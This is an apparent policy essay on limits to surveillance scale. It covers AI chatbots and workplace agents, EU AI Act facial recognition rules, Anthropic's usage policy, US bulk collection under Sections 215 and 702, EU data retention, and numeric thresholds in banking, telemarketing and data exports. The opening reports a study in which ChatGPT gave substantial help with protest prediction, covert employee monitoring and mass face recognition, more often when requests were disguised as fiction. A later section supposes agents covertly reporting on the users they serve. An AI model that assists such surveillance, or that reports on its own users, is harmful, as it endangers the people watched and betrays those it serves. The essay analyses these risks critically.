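The identification experiments required skilled researchers. *ChatGPT as a Surveillance Assistant?* (Hussain 2026) tested how much help an ordinary user could get. Between March and May 2026, the study submitted 110 surveillance requests to the free web version of ChatGPT. Half were plain requests, and half were disguised with tricks such as presenting the request as fiction. ChatGPT gave substantial help with 33 of the 55 plain requests and 40 of the 55 disguised ones.

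The subjects included predicting from public posts whether someone would join a protest. In response to another request, ChatGPT outlined a product that would secretly estimate which employees were likely to resign or make a formal complaint. It also helped with large-scale requests, including designing a face recognition system for 500 cameras and a monitoring platform with a watchlist of 10,000 people. It helped with 11 of the 12 requests that combined several kinds of surveillance.

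These figures don't show how often ChatGPT helps with surveillance, because Hussain refined the requests by trial and error and a single person judged the answers. The study did not measure the cost per person monitored or compare ChatGPT's help with what a search engine would find. Some of the requests were close to ordinary work, since a city planning traffic cameras needs much of the same advice. Still, the study makes it doubtful that a chatbot could tell mass use from targeted use by reading one request. Code that compares a face with a folder of photographs works for ten photographs or ten million, and the user doesn't have to say how many there are.

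Hussain recounts that in February 2025 OpenAI banned accounts it attributed to China that had used ChatGPT to debug a social media monitoring tool. The tool was meant to find human rights demonstrations and report them to the Chinese authorities.

### An agent for every employee

An employer, school or government office can give each person an AI agent that reads their email, documents and screen to help with their work. The same access would let the agent report on that person. Suppose a software company supplies agents to 5,000 employers with 200 staff each. No employer watches more than 200 people, but the company's agents together watch a million. Each agent would still count as targeted under PPD-28, because it watches a particular person assigned to it.

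Agents can also search everyone's data without collecting it. An employer could ask all 200 agents whether their users are planning to complain about management. Each agent would read its own user's messages where they are already stored and answer yes or no. If three answer yes, the employer gets three names. The Council counts only stored data as collected, so by its usage the employer has collected data on three people, even though software searched the messages of 200.

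A government could ask the same kind of question about a million officials to find those most likely to refuse an order or talk to a journalist. It could then remove them before giving the order.

Limiting what these agents may report about their users, and to whom, would work better than banning them from reading email or capping their number. The limit could let an agent warn the security team about a virus, for example, but not answer a manager's questions about the user's opinions or plans. It would protect employees equally well however many of them used agents. A ban on reading email would make the agents useless, and a cap would deprive people of a helpful tool.

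The EU's AI Act has a rule of roughly this kind. It prohibits AI systems that infer people's emotions at work or in education, except for medical or safety reasons, and it applies even if only one worker is affected. However, the European Commission's *Commission Guidelines on prohibited artificial intelligence practices* (2025) limit the ban to emotions inferred from biometric data, such as faces, voices or typing patterns. The ban would not cover an agent that infers a worker's mood from the wording of emails.

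Responsibility is also a problem when many organisations do the monitoring. Sania, Ziosi and Barez (2026), in *From Democracies to Autocracies*, compared six AI systems that states use, including number-plate cameras in the United States and a police platform in China. They concluded that fragmented systems can support authoritarian practices as well as centralised ones can, because they divide accountability among many parties. Agents from several suppliers, answering to thousands of employers, would probably divide it in the same way.

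### If no human reads it

Suppose an AI system reads a million people's messages, finds nothing of interest and deletes its notes. People disagree about whether this is surveillance.

People who think the distinction doesn't fit monitoring by AI agents see privacy as a matter of what other people know about us. Spam filters already scan most email, and hardly anyone feels spied on by them. The British government took a similar view when it defended bulk interception before the European Court of Human Rights in Strasbourg.

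Those who say yes reply that people have reason to be wary of any reader that might report them. The European Commission takes this view of live facial recognition. Police must assess how it affects the rights of passers-by before they use it, even though they are using it to look for someone else. The Strasbourg court also took this view when it rejected the British argument.

The second answer is better for AI, because a system can now act on what it reads without human involvement. In one of Hussain's tests, ChatGPT described a design that would automatically restrict people's travel and suspend their financial services once they crossed a threshold. Someone could lose access to their bank account without any official reading about them. A more useful test is whether the reading can lead to a decision about the person or leave a record that someone could use later. A spam filter usually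 does neither, since it only sorts messages, but an agent that scores officials for loyalty does both, even if every official passes.

### Three meanings of "untargeted" in EU law

The AI Act uses the word "untargeted" to limit facial recognition, but what counts as targeted varies from one practice to another.

| Practice | What makes it targeted | Status in December 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Scraping faces from the internet or security cameras to build a recognition database | A focus on particular people or a group defined in advance | Untargeted scraping banned since February 2025 |
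| Live facial recognition by police in public places | A search for specific people whom police have reason to look for there | Banned since February 2025, with three exceptions |
| Facial recognition by police on recordings | A link to a crime, a threat of one, or a missing person | Bar on untargeted use postponed to December 2027 |

The European Commission's non-binding guidelines compare untargeted scraping to a "vacuum cleaner". They set no maximum size for a group defined in advance, so a police force with a list of a million names could claim that its scraping is targeted. But they do address one form of structuring, in which someone collects faces one group at a time. If the final database is "functionally the same" as one built by untargeted scraping, the ban should apply. Other limits on scale could copy this approach of judging the combined result instead of each part. It would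 not protect the members of a protest movement from a government that collected all their faces but no one else's.

The AI Act's ban covers scraping images of faces but not voice samples or text, so it would not prevent anyone from building a database of the names behind online accounts. EU data protection law still applies to such a database, but the AI Act's national security exemption covers many of the agencies most likely to want one.

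Live facial recognition can't be targeted the way a phone tap can, because the cameras have to scan every face to find one. The Act therefore restricts what police may use it for. They may search for missing people and for victims of abduction, trafficking or sexual exploitation. They may also act against an imminent threat to life or a foreseeable terrorist attack, and look for suspects in listed serious crimes that carry a maximum sentence of at least four years. The country must first pass a law allowing this. A court or independent authority must then approve each use, though in an emergency police can start first and apply within 24 hours. The approval must limit the time, the area and the people sought.

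The European Commission gives the example of police who scan festival visitors against a watchlist in the hope of catching some wanted people, which is prohibited. Police may be allowed to scan the same crowd if they have a photograph of one man wanted for drug trafficking and reason to believe he will be there. The cameras would scan just as many faces in either case, so the law here restricts searching without a particular suspect, not the number of faces scanned.

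Britain is outside the EU and allows more. Its police use vans fitted with live facial recognition to compare passers-by with watchlists. Sania and colleagues also studied this system. In August 2025, the Home Office announced ten more vans for seven police forces.

The rule on recordings is the weakest. It forbids police from using facial recognition in an untargeted way "without any link" to a crime, a criminal proceeding, a real threat of a crime, or the search for a specific missing person. Even a trivial offence provides such a link. In another of the European Commission's examples, police search security footage for a protest organiser who failed to notify the authorities, an offence that carries at most six months in prison. Live recognition would be illegal for such a minor offence, but the Act doesn't prohibit searching the recordings. The Commission doubts that data protection law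 would allow the search, and points out that the European Court of Human Rights found similar methods disproportionate in a Russian case.

The rule on recordings was due to apply from August 2, 2026. But according to *Did the Digital Omnibus delay the EU AI Act?*, an amendment that took effect on July 27 postponed the duties for this class of high-risk systems by 16 months, kept the existing bans, and added two more. Taylor Wessing's *The EU Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026) gives the new date as December 2, 2027, and describes the new bans as relating to "nudifier" apps.

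None of these rules covers an official who asks a language model who is likely to protest. The Act prohibits using only a person's profile or personality to predict whether they will commit a crime, even if the system assesses just one person. That ban wouldn't apply here because attending a lawful protest isn't a crime.

### Anthropic's rule against tracking one person

The surveillance clauses in Anthropic's current usage policy do not depend on scale. Customers may not use Claude to "target or track a person" without consent by monitoring things like their location, communications or associations. The ban includes "analysis of previously collected data", so it applies to someone who wants Claude to search records they already have. The policy is much stricter than the limit Anthropic sought from the Pentagon, which covered only mass surveillance.

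Whether the policy allows someone to identify people who write under pseudonyms depends on the purpose. It prohibits doing so to harass, intimidate, surveil or harm them, but allows journalism and authorised security research without these aims, as well as aggregated or anonymised analysis. An experiment like Lermen's could therefore be acceptable, but a government that used the same method to find its critics would break the rule even if it unmasked only one.

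Employees have less protection than the tracking clause suggests. That clause requires the consent of the person tracked, but an employee who might lose a job by refusing will often give it. A separate clause prohibits tools that monitor devices without the permission of "the system owner", who is usually the employer. Anthropic's *Using Agents According to Our Usage Policy* prohibits monitoring people's online activities "without notification or consent", which an employer could read as permission to monitor anyone who has been told. If the employer uses Claude to evaluate a worker's behaviour, a qualified person must review the result and the worker must be told that AI was involved.

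The policy also lets Anthropic negotiate different restrictions with some government customers if it judges the safeguards adequate. The governments most able to misuse surveillance may therefore work under terms that aren't in the public policy.

These clauses will be hard to enforce. Lermen and colleagues identify people by summarising, searching and ranking. Because each of these steps looks harmless, they doubt that AI companies can reliably block identification. A company is more likely to notice 100,000 similar summaries from one customer than a single summary from a stalker, so even a rule that protects each individual may work mainly against mass use.

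## How limits on bulk surveillance were stretched and enforced

Legislatures and courts, like AI companies, have found limits on surveillance hard to enforce. For about twenty years, they have used inspectors, judges and legal penalties to try to stop American and European governments from collecting everyone's communications data. Most of these limits failed. Officials rarely had to break a rule to continue the collection, because they could usually interpret the rule to allow it or find a way around the rule.

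### How "relevant" came to cover everyone's calls

Section 215 of the Patriot Act let the FBI demand business records for terrorism and espionage investigations, with an order from the Foreign Intelligence Surveillance Court. This court sits in secret and usually hears only the government's side. In March 2006 Congress began requiring the government to show reasonable grounds to believe the records were "relevant to an authorized investigation". That May the court approved the NSA's bulk phone programme under that wording. It ordered large phone companies to hand over daily the records of all their customers' calls.

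The government reasoned that the NSA needed a complete history of calls to find unknown terrorists through a known suspect's contacts, so it considered the whole database relevant even though almost none of the individual records were. It compared this to a grand jury subpoena, which can require a company to produce a roomful of files because a few of them matter.

In May 2015, a federal appeals court in New York rejected the argument in *ACLU v. Clapper* that records are relevant if a future investigation might need them. A subpoena concerns a particular investigation and covers a limited period, whereas the NSA was collecting everything indefinitely. The court called this idea of relevance "unprecedented and unwarranted" and pointed out that the same reasoning would let the government collect data from everyone's financial and medical records. The court seems right, because the word "relevant"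 restricts nothing if every record in the country qualifies. The value of a complete history is a reason to ask Congress for the power to collect one.

The limit failed because the statute was reinterpreted in secret. Someone who read it in 2010 could not have known what "relevant" had come to mean. A contract that bars an AI system from "unconstrained" surveillance has the same weakness if only the customer's lawyers decide what "unconstrained" means.

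### How 40 targets produced 534 million records

Congress replaced the programme with the USA FREEDOM Act in June 2015. The Act banned bulk collection under Section 215 and required each request to use a "specific selection term", such as a person, an account or a device. A term as broad as a state or a phone company did not qualify. To receive ongoing call records, the NSA had to show a reasonable suspicion that its starting number was linked to international terrorism.

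The numbers of targets and records in the table come from the *Statistical Transparency Report Regarding Use of National Security Authorities*. The Office of the Director of National Intelligence (ODNI), which coordinates the American intelligence agencies, publishes the report yearly. The last column gives the ratio of the two numbers.

| Year | Targets | Call records received | Records per target |
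|---|---|---|---|
| 2016 | 42 | 151,230,968 | 3.6 million |
| 2017 | 40 | 534,396,285 | 13.4 million |
| 2018 | 11 | 434,238,543 | 39.5 million |

The last figure for 2018 is too high, because some of that year's records came from orders the court had approved in 2017.

The totals are so large because of contact chaining, which the Act allowed for two "hops". A phone company first supplied the records of the target number's calls. The NSA then sent the other numbers in those records back to the companies and received the call records for those numbers too. In ODNI's example, two hops link one target's phone to six others, with 500 calls on each link. Both ends of a call can produce a record, so each link yields 1,000 records and the target yields 6,000.

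Real phones have many more contacts. Suppose a target's phone had been in touch with 300 numbers, and each of those with 300 others. That makes 90,300 links. If each link carried 75 calls, and each call was recorded at both ends, the NSA would receive about 13.5 million records, close to the average for 2017. A single marketing company among the 300 could add thousands more numbers.

The totals exaggerate how many people the programme reached, since the same call could appear several times. In May 2018 the NSA became able to count separate phone numbers, and it counted 19.4 million by the end of the year, including some foreign and business numbers. The programme was still far narrower than collecting everybody's calls. But after the jump in 2017, Just Security's *The Intel Community’s Annual Transparency Report Raises More Questions Than It Answers* reasonably suggested that the reform might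 not be working as Congress intended.

The selection term limited where a search could start but not how much came back. Because every record depended on a selector, the collection was targeted by PPD-28's test, but it was probably bulk by the National Research Council's test, unless everyone who had called a suspect's contacts was also a target. An AI agent that investigates one person and follows up every lead could widen its search in the same way, and it would not stop at two hops unless someone set that limit.

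Errors also multiplied along the chain. In early 2018, NSA analysts noticed that phone companies had sent records the agency had no authority to receive. According to Martin (2019), Ben Huebner, ODNI's chief civil liberties officer, explained that an error in the first hop also brought in all the records from the second. The NSA could not separate the lawful records from the others, so it began deleting everything it had collected under this power since 2015. It fixed the fault and resumed collection, but then over-collected again. The agency stopped the programme in early 2019 because it had decided the programme was not worth the cost and the legal trouble. The power expired in March 2020.

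### Hundreds of thousands of chosen targets

Section 702, which Congress added to the Foreign Intelligence Surveillance Act (FISA) in 2008, looks like a clear example of targeted collection. It let agencies obtain the communications of foreigners abroad from American phone and internet companies. The surveillance court approved the categories of intelligence and the procedures once a year, and agency staff chose the targets. For each phone number or email address, staff had to explain in writing why its user was probably a foreigner abroad and likely to have or communicate foreign intelligence. ODNI's *Annual Statistical Transparency Report* (2026) states that "bulk collection is not permitted".

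The agencies had about 89,000 targets in 2013, 165,000 in 2018 and 349,823 in 2025. These are estimates, since someone with two email addresses that nobody has connected counts twice, while a whole organisation can count once. But the same method produced all three figures, so the growth is probably real. The agencies had only 606 targets in 2025 under the parts of FISA that require a judge to find probable cause for each one. The gap is partly because those parts protect Americans and people in the United States.

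The limit weakened as targets accumulated. The law set no maximum number of targets and didn't require that they be suspected of anything, so each new target could be lawful however many came before it. In 2024, Congress also widened the pool of possible targets by adding international drug trafficking to the definition of foreign intelligence. The surveillance court refused the first application under the new category because the rules for handling Americans' data were too loose, but approved an amended version two months later.

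When people write to a target, their messages end up in the database through incidental collection. If each target exchanged messages with 50 different people, the agencies would hold messages from about 17.5 million people who were not targets. Nobody knows how many of the people whose messages are collected this way are American, and ODNI told Congress in 2017 that it could not produce a reliable estimate.

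Agencies can then search the stored messages for a particular American without a warrant. The digital rights group EFF calls these "backdoor searches", because they give the FBI messages it would normally need a warrant to intercept. The government replies that a search collects nothing new and can help the person concerned. In 2025, the FBI used 786 search terms mainly to protect the American they referred to, such as a hacker's intended victim. It used about five times as many terms about targets or subjects of its investigations.

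In a ruling published in 2023, the surveillance court described a batch search in which the FBI looked for more than 19,000 donors to a congressional campaign. The Justice Department found that only eight of the search terms had strong enough ties to foreign influence to comply with the rules. Each donor was a separate search term, so the search targeted specific individuals even though it was run on a mass scale.

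Tighter rules on searching seem to have worked better than the limit on collection. The FBI introduced new approval procedures, and in 2024 Congress wrote them into law. Staff now need a written reason and approval from a supervisor or lawyer before they search for an American, and the Justice Department audits every such search within 180 days. The FBI used 119,383 search terms for Americans in 2022, 57,094 in 2023, 5,518 in 2024 and 7,413 in 2025. These figures count each term once however often staff use it, so the number of searches is higher, but this is unlikely to explain a fall of more than 90%.

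### A law that expired while the collection continued

Section 702 lapsed for the first time on June 12, 2026, after the House failed to extend it. Privacy was part of the reason, but Democrats also refused to support an extension while Bill Pulte was in line to become acting Director of National Intelligence. President Trump opposed one unless Congress linked it to an election bill, according to the American Subcontractors Association's *FISA Section 702 Lapses as Congress and White House Clash Over Extension* (2026).

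The collection continued. The Congressional Research Service's *The Impact of FISA Section 702's Repeal* (2026) explains that orders the court has already issued remain valid until they expire, and that the court reportedly approved a one-year authorisation in March. The Brennan Center calculates that this authorisation runs until March 17, 2027. After that, the government would generally need a separate order, based on probable cause, for each target it wants to monitor through American companies. Two senior Republican senators have asked the administration to draft an executive order, if necessary, to fill the gap.

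In November, the heads of national intelligence, the Justice Department and the CIA asked Congress to restore FISA Section 702. Supporters want to attach it to the annual defence bill, which Congress has to pass. Baratta (2026) points out in *Intelligence Hawks Plot to Sneak Through Warrantless Spying* that supporters have a reason to hurry, because the incoming Democratic majority would probably reform the programme. More than 25 civil society groups objected on November 12 that Congress would be acting without a proper debate. As of November 18, negotiators had not settled whether the defence bill would restore Section 702, according to *The restoration of FISA Section 702 and the warrant dispute* (2026).

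The agencies have a serious case for renewal. The government says over 60% of the president's daily intelligence briefing draws on this collection, Michigan Public (2026) reports. The main dispute is about searches for Americans' private messages. Civil society groups want Congress to require a warrant or other court order before an agency runs one. In *United States v. Hasbajrami*, a federal district court held that such searches ordinarily need a warrant. The Congressional Research Service's *United States v. Hasbajrami and the Warrant Requirement* describes it as the first court to reach that conclusion, and the case was on appeal when the analysis appeared. A warrant rule would protect only Americans, so it would not change the surveillance of the 349,823 targets.

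### Buying what the law restricts the state from demanding

American agencies can avoid many of these rules by buying data instead of demanding it. Phone apps collect their users' locations, data brokers buy and combine the records, and agencies buy them from the brokers. Lawyers call such data commercially available information.

The government argues that *Carpenter* requires a warrant only when the state compels a company to hand over records, so buying them from a willing broker is not a search. The Defense Intelligence Agency told Congress in 2021 that it did not read *Carpenter* as requiring a warrant for purchased data. There is some sense in this, since it would be odd if a hedge fund or a foreign spy service could buy a list that the FBI could not. But the FBI, unlike a hedge fund, can arrest people. The broker's consent also doesn't protect the person whose movements are on the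 list, and that person's privacy was the Supreme Court's concern in both *Carpenter* and *Chatrie*.

Just Security's *AI and the Commercial Data Loophole* collects press reports of military purchases of commercial data. US Special Operations Command bought access to location data from a Muslim prayer app with more than 98 million downloads. Several branches of the military reportedly bought access to a database of internet traffic that grows by more than 100 billion records a day. The Defense Department admits that it buys such data but has not revealed how much.

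An agency can still restrict itself. The Defense Intelligence Agency told Congress that its staff needed special permission to search Americans' location data and had received it five times in two and a half years. That is a low number, but the agency set the rule itself and could drop it.

The formal limits are vague. A 2024 policy framework requires agencies to decide for themselves whether purchased data is sensitive. One test is whether the data contains a "substantial" volume of Americans' identifiable information, but each agency judges what is substantial. Just Security objects that the framework doesn't list location data as sensitive.

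The Fourth Amendment Is Not For Sale Act would close much of the gap by barring agencies from buying certain data that they would otherwise need a warrant to get. The House passed it 219 to 199 in April 2024, but the Senate never took it up. Similar bills are pending.

The limit on call records failed here because Congress had restricted one way of getting the data and the agencies had another. A rule about what data the state may hold or search, however it got the data, would have been harder to avoid.

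### Targeted retention that covered much of the country

European governments have mostly required phone and internet companies to keep the data for the police. In 2014 the Court of Justice of the European Union struck down an EU directive that made companies keep everyone's traffic and location data for six months to two years. In *Tele2 Sverige* (2016) it ruled that EU countries may not require such general retention to fight crime, but may require targeted retention, limited for example to a group of people or an area linked to serious crime. This ruling is probably the clearest attempt by any court to make governments replace mass surveillance with targeted surveillance.

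Belgium passed a new law in July 2022, after its Constitutional Court had annulled two earlier ones. Companies must keep data for six months in any judicial district with at least three serious offences a year per 1,000 residents, and for up to twelve months where the rate is higher. If a district's rate is below three, the same test applies to each police zone within it. The law also covers places that need special protection, such as airports, railway stations and prisons. Critics warned that these areas would together cover most or all of the country.

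Denmark's law of March 2022 divides the country into squares three kilometres on each side. It allows data retention in a square if the number of serious crimes reported there, or of residents convicted of serious crimes, is at least 1.5 times the national average. The law compares numbers of crimes rather than crimes per resident. If half of all serious crime happened in a tenth of the squares, those squares would average five times the national figure, and they would be the towns, where most people live. A fairly small share of Denmark's land can therefore include much of its population, as well as anyone who travels through.

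In April 2022, in a case from Ireland, the Court accepted that countries may choose areas by their average crime rate, without evidence against any particular person. It did not say how high the rate must be. The Belgian and Danish criteria are therefore of a kind the Court allows, but a low enough threshold makes the exception the rule again. Each district qualifies on its own figures, and the test does not take into account how much of the country the districts cover together. In its guidelines on face databases, the European Commission asks whether the combined result is "functionally the same" as a banned database, and a similar test would help here.

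A much narrower map would single out people in poor neighbourhoods with high crime. Governments can reasonably say that the Court asked them to draw lines that are either very broad or rather unfair.

In 2020 the Court also created an exception that lets a country order general retention for a limited period if it faces a genuine and serious threat to national security. France has relied on one-year orders since 2021, and Denmark issued its first in March 2022. The time limit adds little protection if a government renews the order every year. But in the Irish case, the Court refused to let police use this data to investigate ordinary serious crime, which Denmark had wanted to allow.

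In September 2022 the EU's Court of Justice rejected a German law that required general retention of traffic and location data, even though the law limited retention to four or ten weeks. But in April 2024 the court allowed general retention of internet addresses to identify people suspected of ordinary offences such as copyright infringement, if companies store the addresses separately from other data about the user.

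### What made governments stop

The bulk phone programme ended because of a leak. In February 2013 the Supreme Court threw out a challenge to Section 702 because the plaintiffs could not prove that the government had intercepted their messages. In June *The Guardian* published an order leaked by Snowden that required a Verizon company to hand over all its call records. The American Civil Liberties Union was a customer of that company, so it could prove that the NSA had the group's call records, which led to the ruling in *ACLU v. Clapper*. But leaks are not a reliable check on surveillance, and Snowden's also exposed lawful operations.

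Courts enforced limits much better when they heard both sides. The surveillance court approved the bulk programme more than thirty times after hearing only the government. European judges, who also heard from privacy groups, repeatedly struck down data retention laws, although governments kept passing new ones.

Published statistics did not directly stop any surveillance, but without them nobody outside the government would have known that 40 targets could produce 534 million records. The lack of such figures for purchased data is one reason the debate over buying it has made so little progress.

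Expiry dates may have done the most to enforce the limits. Section 215 was due to expire in June 2015, so Congress had to reform it or lose it. The Congressional Research Service's *FISA Section 702 and the 2024 Reforming Intelligence and Securing America Act* notes that Congress has generally changed Section 702 when renewing it. Those changes can loosen the law as well as tighten it, as the addition of drug trafficking showed. But a law with an expiry date lapses if Congress can't agree on renewing it, as happened with Section 702, whereas a deadlock over purchased data lets the purchases continue.

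The intelligence agencies, however, believe that most breaches were honest mistakes and that the oversight system caught them. ODNI says the Justice Department reviews every NSA targeting decision under Section 702, and the agencies report every violation they identify to the court and to Congress. The agencies may then have to delete the data or retrain staff.

There is good evidence that deliberate violations were rare. In 2014 the Privacy and Civil Liberties Oversight Board found no sign that anyone had deliberately evaded the limits in Section 702. In 2013 the NSA's inspector general counted only twelve cases of intentional misuse of the agency's surveillance systems in ten years, several of them by staff spying on partners or former partners. The agency's own analysts also found the fault that led it to delete its call records in 2018.

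Honest mistakes can go uncorrected for years. In early 2009 the government told the surveillance court that the NSA was checking new phone records every day against a list of 17,835 numbers, of which only 1,935 met the required standard of suspicion. The practice had gone on for more than two years. Judge Reggie Walton wrote that this part of the safeguards had "never functioned effectively", and he made the NSA seek the court's approval for each search until it had fixed the problem.

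The agencies' view also covers only breaches of the rules. The broad reading of "relevant", the two hops, the growing list of foreign targets and the purchases from brokers all followed the rules as the government understood them, and so did the Belgian and Danish maps. An inspector who checked the NSA's phone programme in 2012 might have found a few improper searches, but would have had to record the database itself as lawful, because a court had approved it.

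## How numerical limits fared in banking, telemarketing, data exports and chips

Officials stretched many surveillance rules by reinterpreting vague words such as "relevant". A figure such as $10,000 can't be reinterpreted that way, so legislators who want a firmer limit on scale often choose a number or a technical definition. People respond by staying just below the number or building something the definition doesn't cover, and the government then has to decide whether to change the rule to cover what they did.

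### Cash deposits below $10,000

Under the Bank Secrecy Act of 1970 and its regulations, American banks must report cash transactions of more than $10,000 to the Treasury. Like the 500-letter count in election law, this threshold triggers disclosure but doesn't forbid anything. The Treasury could have required customers to report too, but it left the reporting to the banks. A bank must also add up all the cash it knows one person has paid in on the same business day.

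The obvious way to avoid the rule is to spread the money over several days or several banks. Drug traffickers did this, and several federal appeals courts did not regard it as a crime, according to the U.S. Department of Justice's *2033. Structuring*, an archived guide for prosecutors. Congress made the practice, known as structuring, an offence in 1986, sixteen years after the original Act.

The best-known defendant was Waldemar Ratzlaf, who ran up a debt of $160,000 playing blackjack at a casino in Reno, Nevada, in October 1988 and came back a week later with $100,000 in cash. The casino told him it would have to report any cash payment above $10,000 but could accept a cashier's cheque. It lent him a limousine and an employee to take him round the local banks, where he bought cheques for less than $10,000, each from a different bank, so that no bank could see the total. The government did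 not allege that the cash came from crime, but a jury convicted him of structuring.

In *Ratzlaf v. United States* (1994), the Supreme Court reversed the conviction by five votes to four. The law punished only people who broke it "willfully", and the majority held that prosecutors had to prove Ratzlaf knew structuring was illegal, not just that he meant to avoid a report. Justice Ruth Bader Ginsburg gave the example of a shopkeeper who deposits $9,500 twice a week instead of making one larger deposit, to reduce her risk of a tax audit. The government conceded that it could prosecute her under its reading of the law.

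Prosecutors had to drop many pending cases because investigators had not collected evidence of what the defendants knew about the law. Congress took eight months to remove the word "willfully" from the offence. Since September 1994 prosecutors have had to prove only that someone split the money to avoid a report, so Ginsburg's shopkeeper would now be guilty. The maximum sentence is five years, according to FindLaw's *Structuring transactions to evade reporting requirement prohibited*. It rises to ten if the structuring accompanies another crime or is part of a pattern of illegal activity involving more than $100,000 in a year.

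This change made structuring easier to prosecute, but it also exposed people who had done nothing else wrong to prosecution. The government had tried to take such people's money even before the change. In a 1992 case that Ginsburg cites, it sought forfeiture of a cash gift because the recipient had deposited it in several parts. The giver, an elderly woman, kept hundreds of thousands of dollars in her house, and the recipient said he feared a report might lead burglars to her. An appeals court ruled that a jury could believe him.

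The Internal Revenue Service (IRS) later seized many bank accounts only because the deposits looked structured. In 2017 the Treasury's inspector general for tax administration examined a sample of these seizures and found that the money came from a legal source in about nine out of ten cases where the source could be determined. The IRS had promised in 2014 to stop most such seizures, and Congress wrote a similar limit into law in 2019. Structuring deposits is still an offence even when no other wrongdoing is involved.

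Inflation has also tightened the rule without a vote. The $10,000 threshold dates from the early 1970s, when that sum was worth more than $70,000 in today's money, so banks now report many transactions that would have been too small to report then.

### What a telephone dialler has the capacity to do

The Telephone Consumer Protection Act of 1991 regulates callers by the machine they use. It bars most autodialler calls to mobile phones unless the recipient has agreed. The Act defines an autodialler as equipment with "the capacity" to store or produce telephone numbers "using a random or sequential number generator", and to dial them (Levenson, 2021, *Supreme Court Sides with Facebook and Limits Federal Robocall Ban*). Telemarketers at the time used such machines to call every possible number in turn, including emergency lines.

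This is the closest precedent for a capability limit on AI, although the Act restricts calls from the machine, not its sale or ownership. Even a single text can break the law, and the recipient can sue for $500 or more. Lawyers filed more than 4,000 complaints under the Act in 2017, according to Ropes & Gray's *D.C. Circuit Rolls Back the FCC's Expansive Order Targeting Telephone Marketing* (2018).

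Over time companies acquired lists of customers and no longer needed to dial at random. The Federal Communications Commission (FCC), which administers the Act, tried to make the old definition cover machines that dialled from these lists. In 2003 it ruled that the definition included predictive diallers. In 2015 it reaffirmed this and ruled that a device's capacity included what it could do after modification. Mondaq's *Back To The Statute* points out that this arguably covered every smartphone in America, since anyone can install software that dials from a list.

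In *ACA International v. FCC* (2018), the federal appeals court in Washington unanimously set aside the FCC's 2015 ruling on autodiallers. Judge Sri Srinivasan treated capacity as a matter of degree, since some devices become autodiallers at the flip of a switch while others need much more work. The court objected to the "eye-popping sweep" of the agency's reading, under which smartphone owners would constantly have risked breaking the law. But the court gave no definition of its own, as the law firm Perkins Coie notes, so companies still could not be sure which machines the Act covered.

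In *Facebook, Inc. v. Duguid* (2021), the Supreme Court avoided the question of potential capacity by narrowing what the machine must have the capacity to do. It held that an autodialler must be able to use a random or sequential number generator to store or produce phone numbers. Noah Duguid had received texts from Facebook warning him about logins to an account he didn't have. *Court says Facebook did not violate anti-spam law* (Romoser, 2021) describes these as "targeted texts", which Facebook sent to numbers in its database rather than to random ones. Justice Sonia Sotomayor wrote that Duguid's broader reading would capture "virtually all modern cell phones", according to Courthouse News.

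The decision left most modern diallers outside the definition, because they call from lists. The Act still restricts crude machines that call everybody, though hardly anyone uses them now. Software that texts ten million people from a list no longer counts as an autodialler. In surveillance law's terms, the definition covers only calling without selection, and using a list is a form of selection. An AI campaign bot that writes to every voter on a roll would probably fall outside the definition too.

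The Act's restriction on calls that use an artificial or prerecorded voice has lasted better because it applies to the call rather than the machine that dials it. The FCC ruled in 2024 that AI-generated voices count as artificial. The restriction therefore helps somewhat against automated phone calls, but it doesn't cover ordinary text messages.

A law on AI systems with "the capacity for mass persuasion" would have the same problem. If capacity includes what a system could do after small changes, the law covers every chatbot, since a few lines of code can make a chatbot write to a million people in turn. If it means only what the system does as sold, the seller can avoid the law by leaving those lines out and letting the customer add them. Courts faced this choice with telephone autodialers, which are much simpler than AI systems, and the resulting definition excludes most of the dialers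 now in use.

### A different number for each kind of data

The Justice Department took the opposite approach in its rule on data exports, counting people and ignoring the technology. The rule, set out in the Federal Register's *Preventing Access to U.S. Sensitive Personal Data and Government-Related Data* (2025), took effect on April 8, 2025. It prohibits or restricts deals that would give China, Russia and four other countries, or people and companies linked to them, access to Americans' sensitive data in bulk. Data brokers may not sell them such data, but some other deals are allowed under security conditions.

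The Code of Federal Regulations' *Bulk* sets a separate threshold for each kind of data.

| Kind of data | Bulk if it covers more than |
|---|---|
| Human genomes | 100 people |
| Other detailed molecular data, such as proteins | 1,000 people |
| Biometric identifiers, such as face scans and voice prints | 1,000 people |
| Precise location | 1,000 devices |
| Health | 10,000 people |
| Finances | 10,000 people |
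| Linked identifiers, such as an account number with a phone's advertising code | 100,000 people |

The thresholds are lowest for data that people cannot change, such as a genome. If a collection mixes several kinds of data, the lowest applicable threshold governs. Data counts toward the threshold even if it is encrypted or names have been removed. Privacy World's *Transferring U.S. Data Overseas* (2025) says some of the thresholds are low for anything called "bulk". That is a fair criticism, since one threshold is a thousand phones, which a large office building could hold.

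This definition of bulk depends on the number of people, which neither PPD-28 nor the National Research Council treated as decisive. A broker who sells the movements of 2,000 Americans is selling in bulk even if someone chose each of them individually. The rule would therefore cover individually tailored use at scale if that use were a data sale.

The rule also covers government-related data in any amount, such as location data from sensitive sites or data that a seller markets as being about federal employees. A foreign spy service may gain more from one official's movements than from 100,000 shoppers' account numbers. Like the EU's code of practice on AI, the rule treats such people separately, which is sensible if legislators can identify the important targets in advance.

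To prevent companies from splitting a large deal into smaller ones, the rule adds up all deals in the preceding 12 months between the same American seller and the same foreign buyer. It also prohibits any transaction whose purpose is to avoid its limits, and wilful violations of the rule can lead to prison.

The limit's weak point is that it combines transactions only when both parties are the same. Suppose ten American brokers each sell the locations of 900 phones to one Chinese company. The buyer gets data on up to 9,000 phones, but no pair of parties passes 1,000. If the buyer planned this, the clause on evasion should cover it, but the sellers may not know about each other, and a seller who meant only to sell data on 900 phones has not evaded the limit.

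It is too early to judge how well the rule works. The Justice Department said that for the first three months it would not prioritise civil cases against companies trying in good faith to comply. No penalty under the rule seems to be public so far, which may mean that companies are obeying it or that little effort has gone into finding violations.

### Chips built to fit the rule

In October 2022, the US Commerce Department's Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) restricted sales of advanced AI chips to China in *Implementation of Additional Export Controls* (2022). A chip needed a licence, which BIS would normally refuse, if it met both of two thresholds. The first was a performance score of 4,800, calculated by multiplying the trillions of operations a chip can do per second by the number of bits in each number it works on. Nvidia's A100, then a standard chip for training AI models, does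 312 trillion operations per second on 16-bit numbers, so it scores 4,992. The second threshold was the speed at which the chip exchanges data with other chips, which ArentFox Schiff's *Summary of ECCN Changes* (2022) gives as 600 gigabytes per second.

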